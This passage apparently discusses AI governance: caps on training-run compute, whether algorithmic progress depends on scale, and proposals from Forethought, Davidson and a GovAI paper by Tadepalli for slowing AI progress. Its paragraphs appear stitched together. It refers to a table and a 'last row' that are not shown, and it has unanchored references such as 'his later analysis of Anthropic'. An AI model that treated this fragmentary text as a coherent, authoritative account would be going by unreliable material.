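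Until a capped run matches a 10²⁶ run with today's recipe, all this progress only catches up to a level that uncapped models had already reached. If most past gains depended on growing runs, the true rate is closer to the lower rows. The cap would then stay effective for longer, and Forethought concludes that a ban on research would be less necessary. The last row is too optimistic as a forecast because it assumes that nobody finds another innovation like mixture-of-experts that yields gains below the cap. The table also leaves out post-training.

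Scale dependence has the opposite implication for plans like the AI 2040 proposal, which would slow algorithmic progress while raising the largest training runs from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. Forethought doubts that progress would slow as planned, because larger runs would make scale-dependent innovations more valuable and easier to notice. Researchers might find them even without looking for them.

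If Davidson is right that the bias in r is small and that small experiments may be enough, a cap on run size would offer much weaker protection. Companies could discover better recipes in runs far below the limit, and AI researchers could speed up the search. The cap would still prevent any gains that appear only in larger runs.

In GovAI's paper, Tadepalli suggests that a government trying to slow AI should instead concentrate on efficiency, because the efficiency condition in his model is closest to failing. At his central estimate, reducing the returns to efficiency research by about 6% would prevent an explosion in the model. But he doesn't explain how a government would enforce this, and the uncertainty in the estimate is far larger than 6%, so a regulator couldn't know whether it had done enough.

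In his later analysis of Anthropic, he favours limiting the total compute a company uses for research and development. These limits would restrict experiments as well as the final run, and regulators might find chips easier to count than algorithmic improvements. If only single runs were capped, a company could still run as many experiments just below the cap as its hardware allowed.
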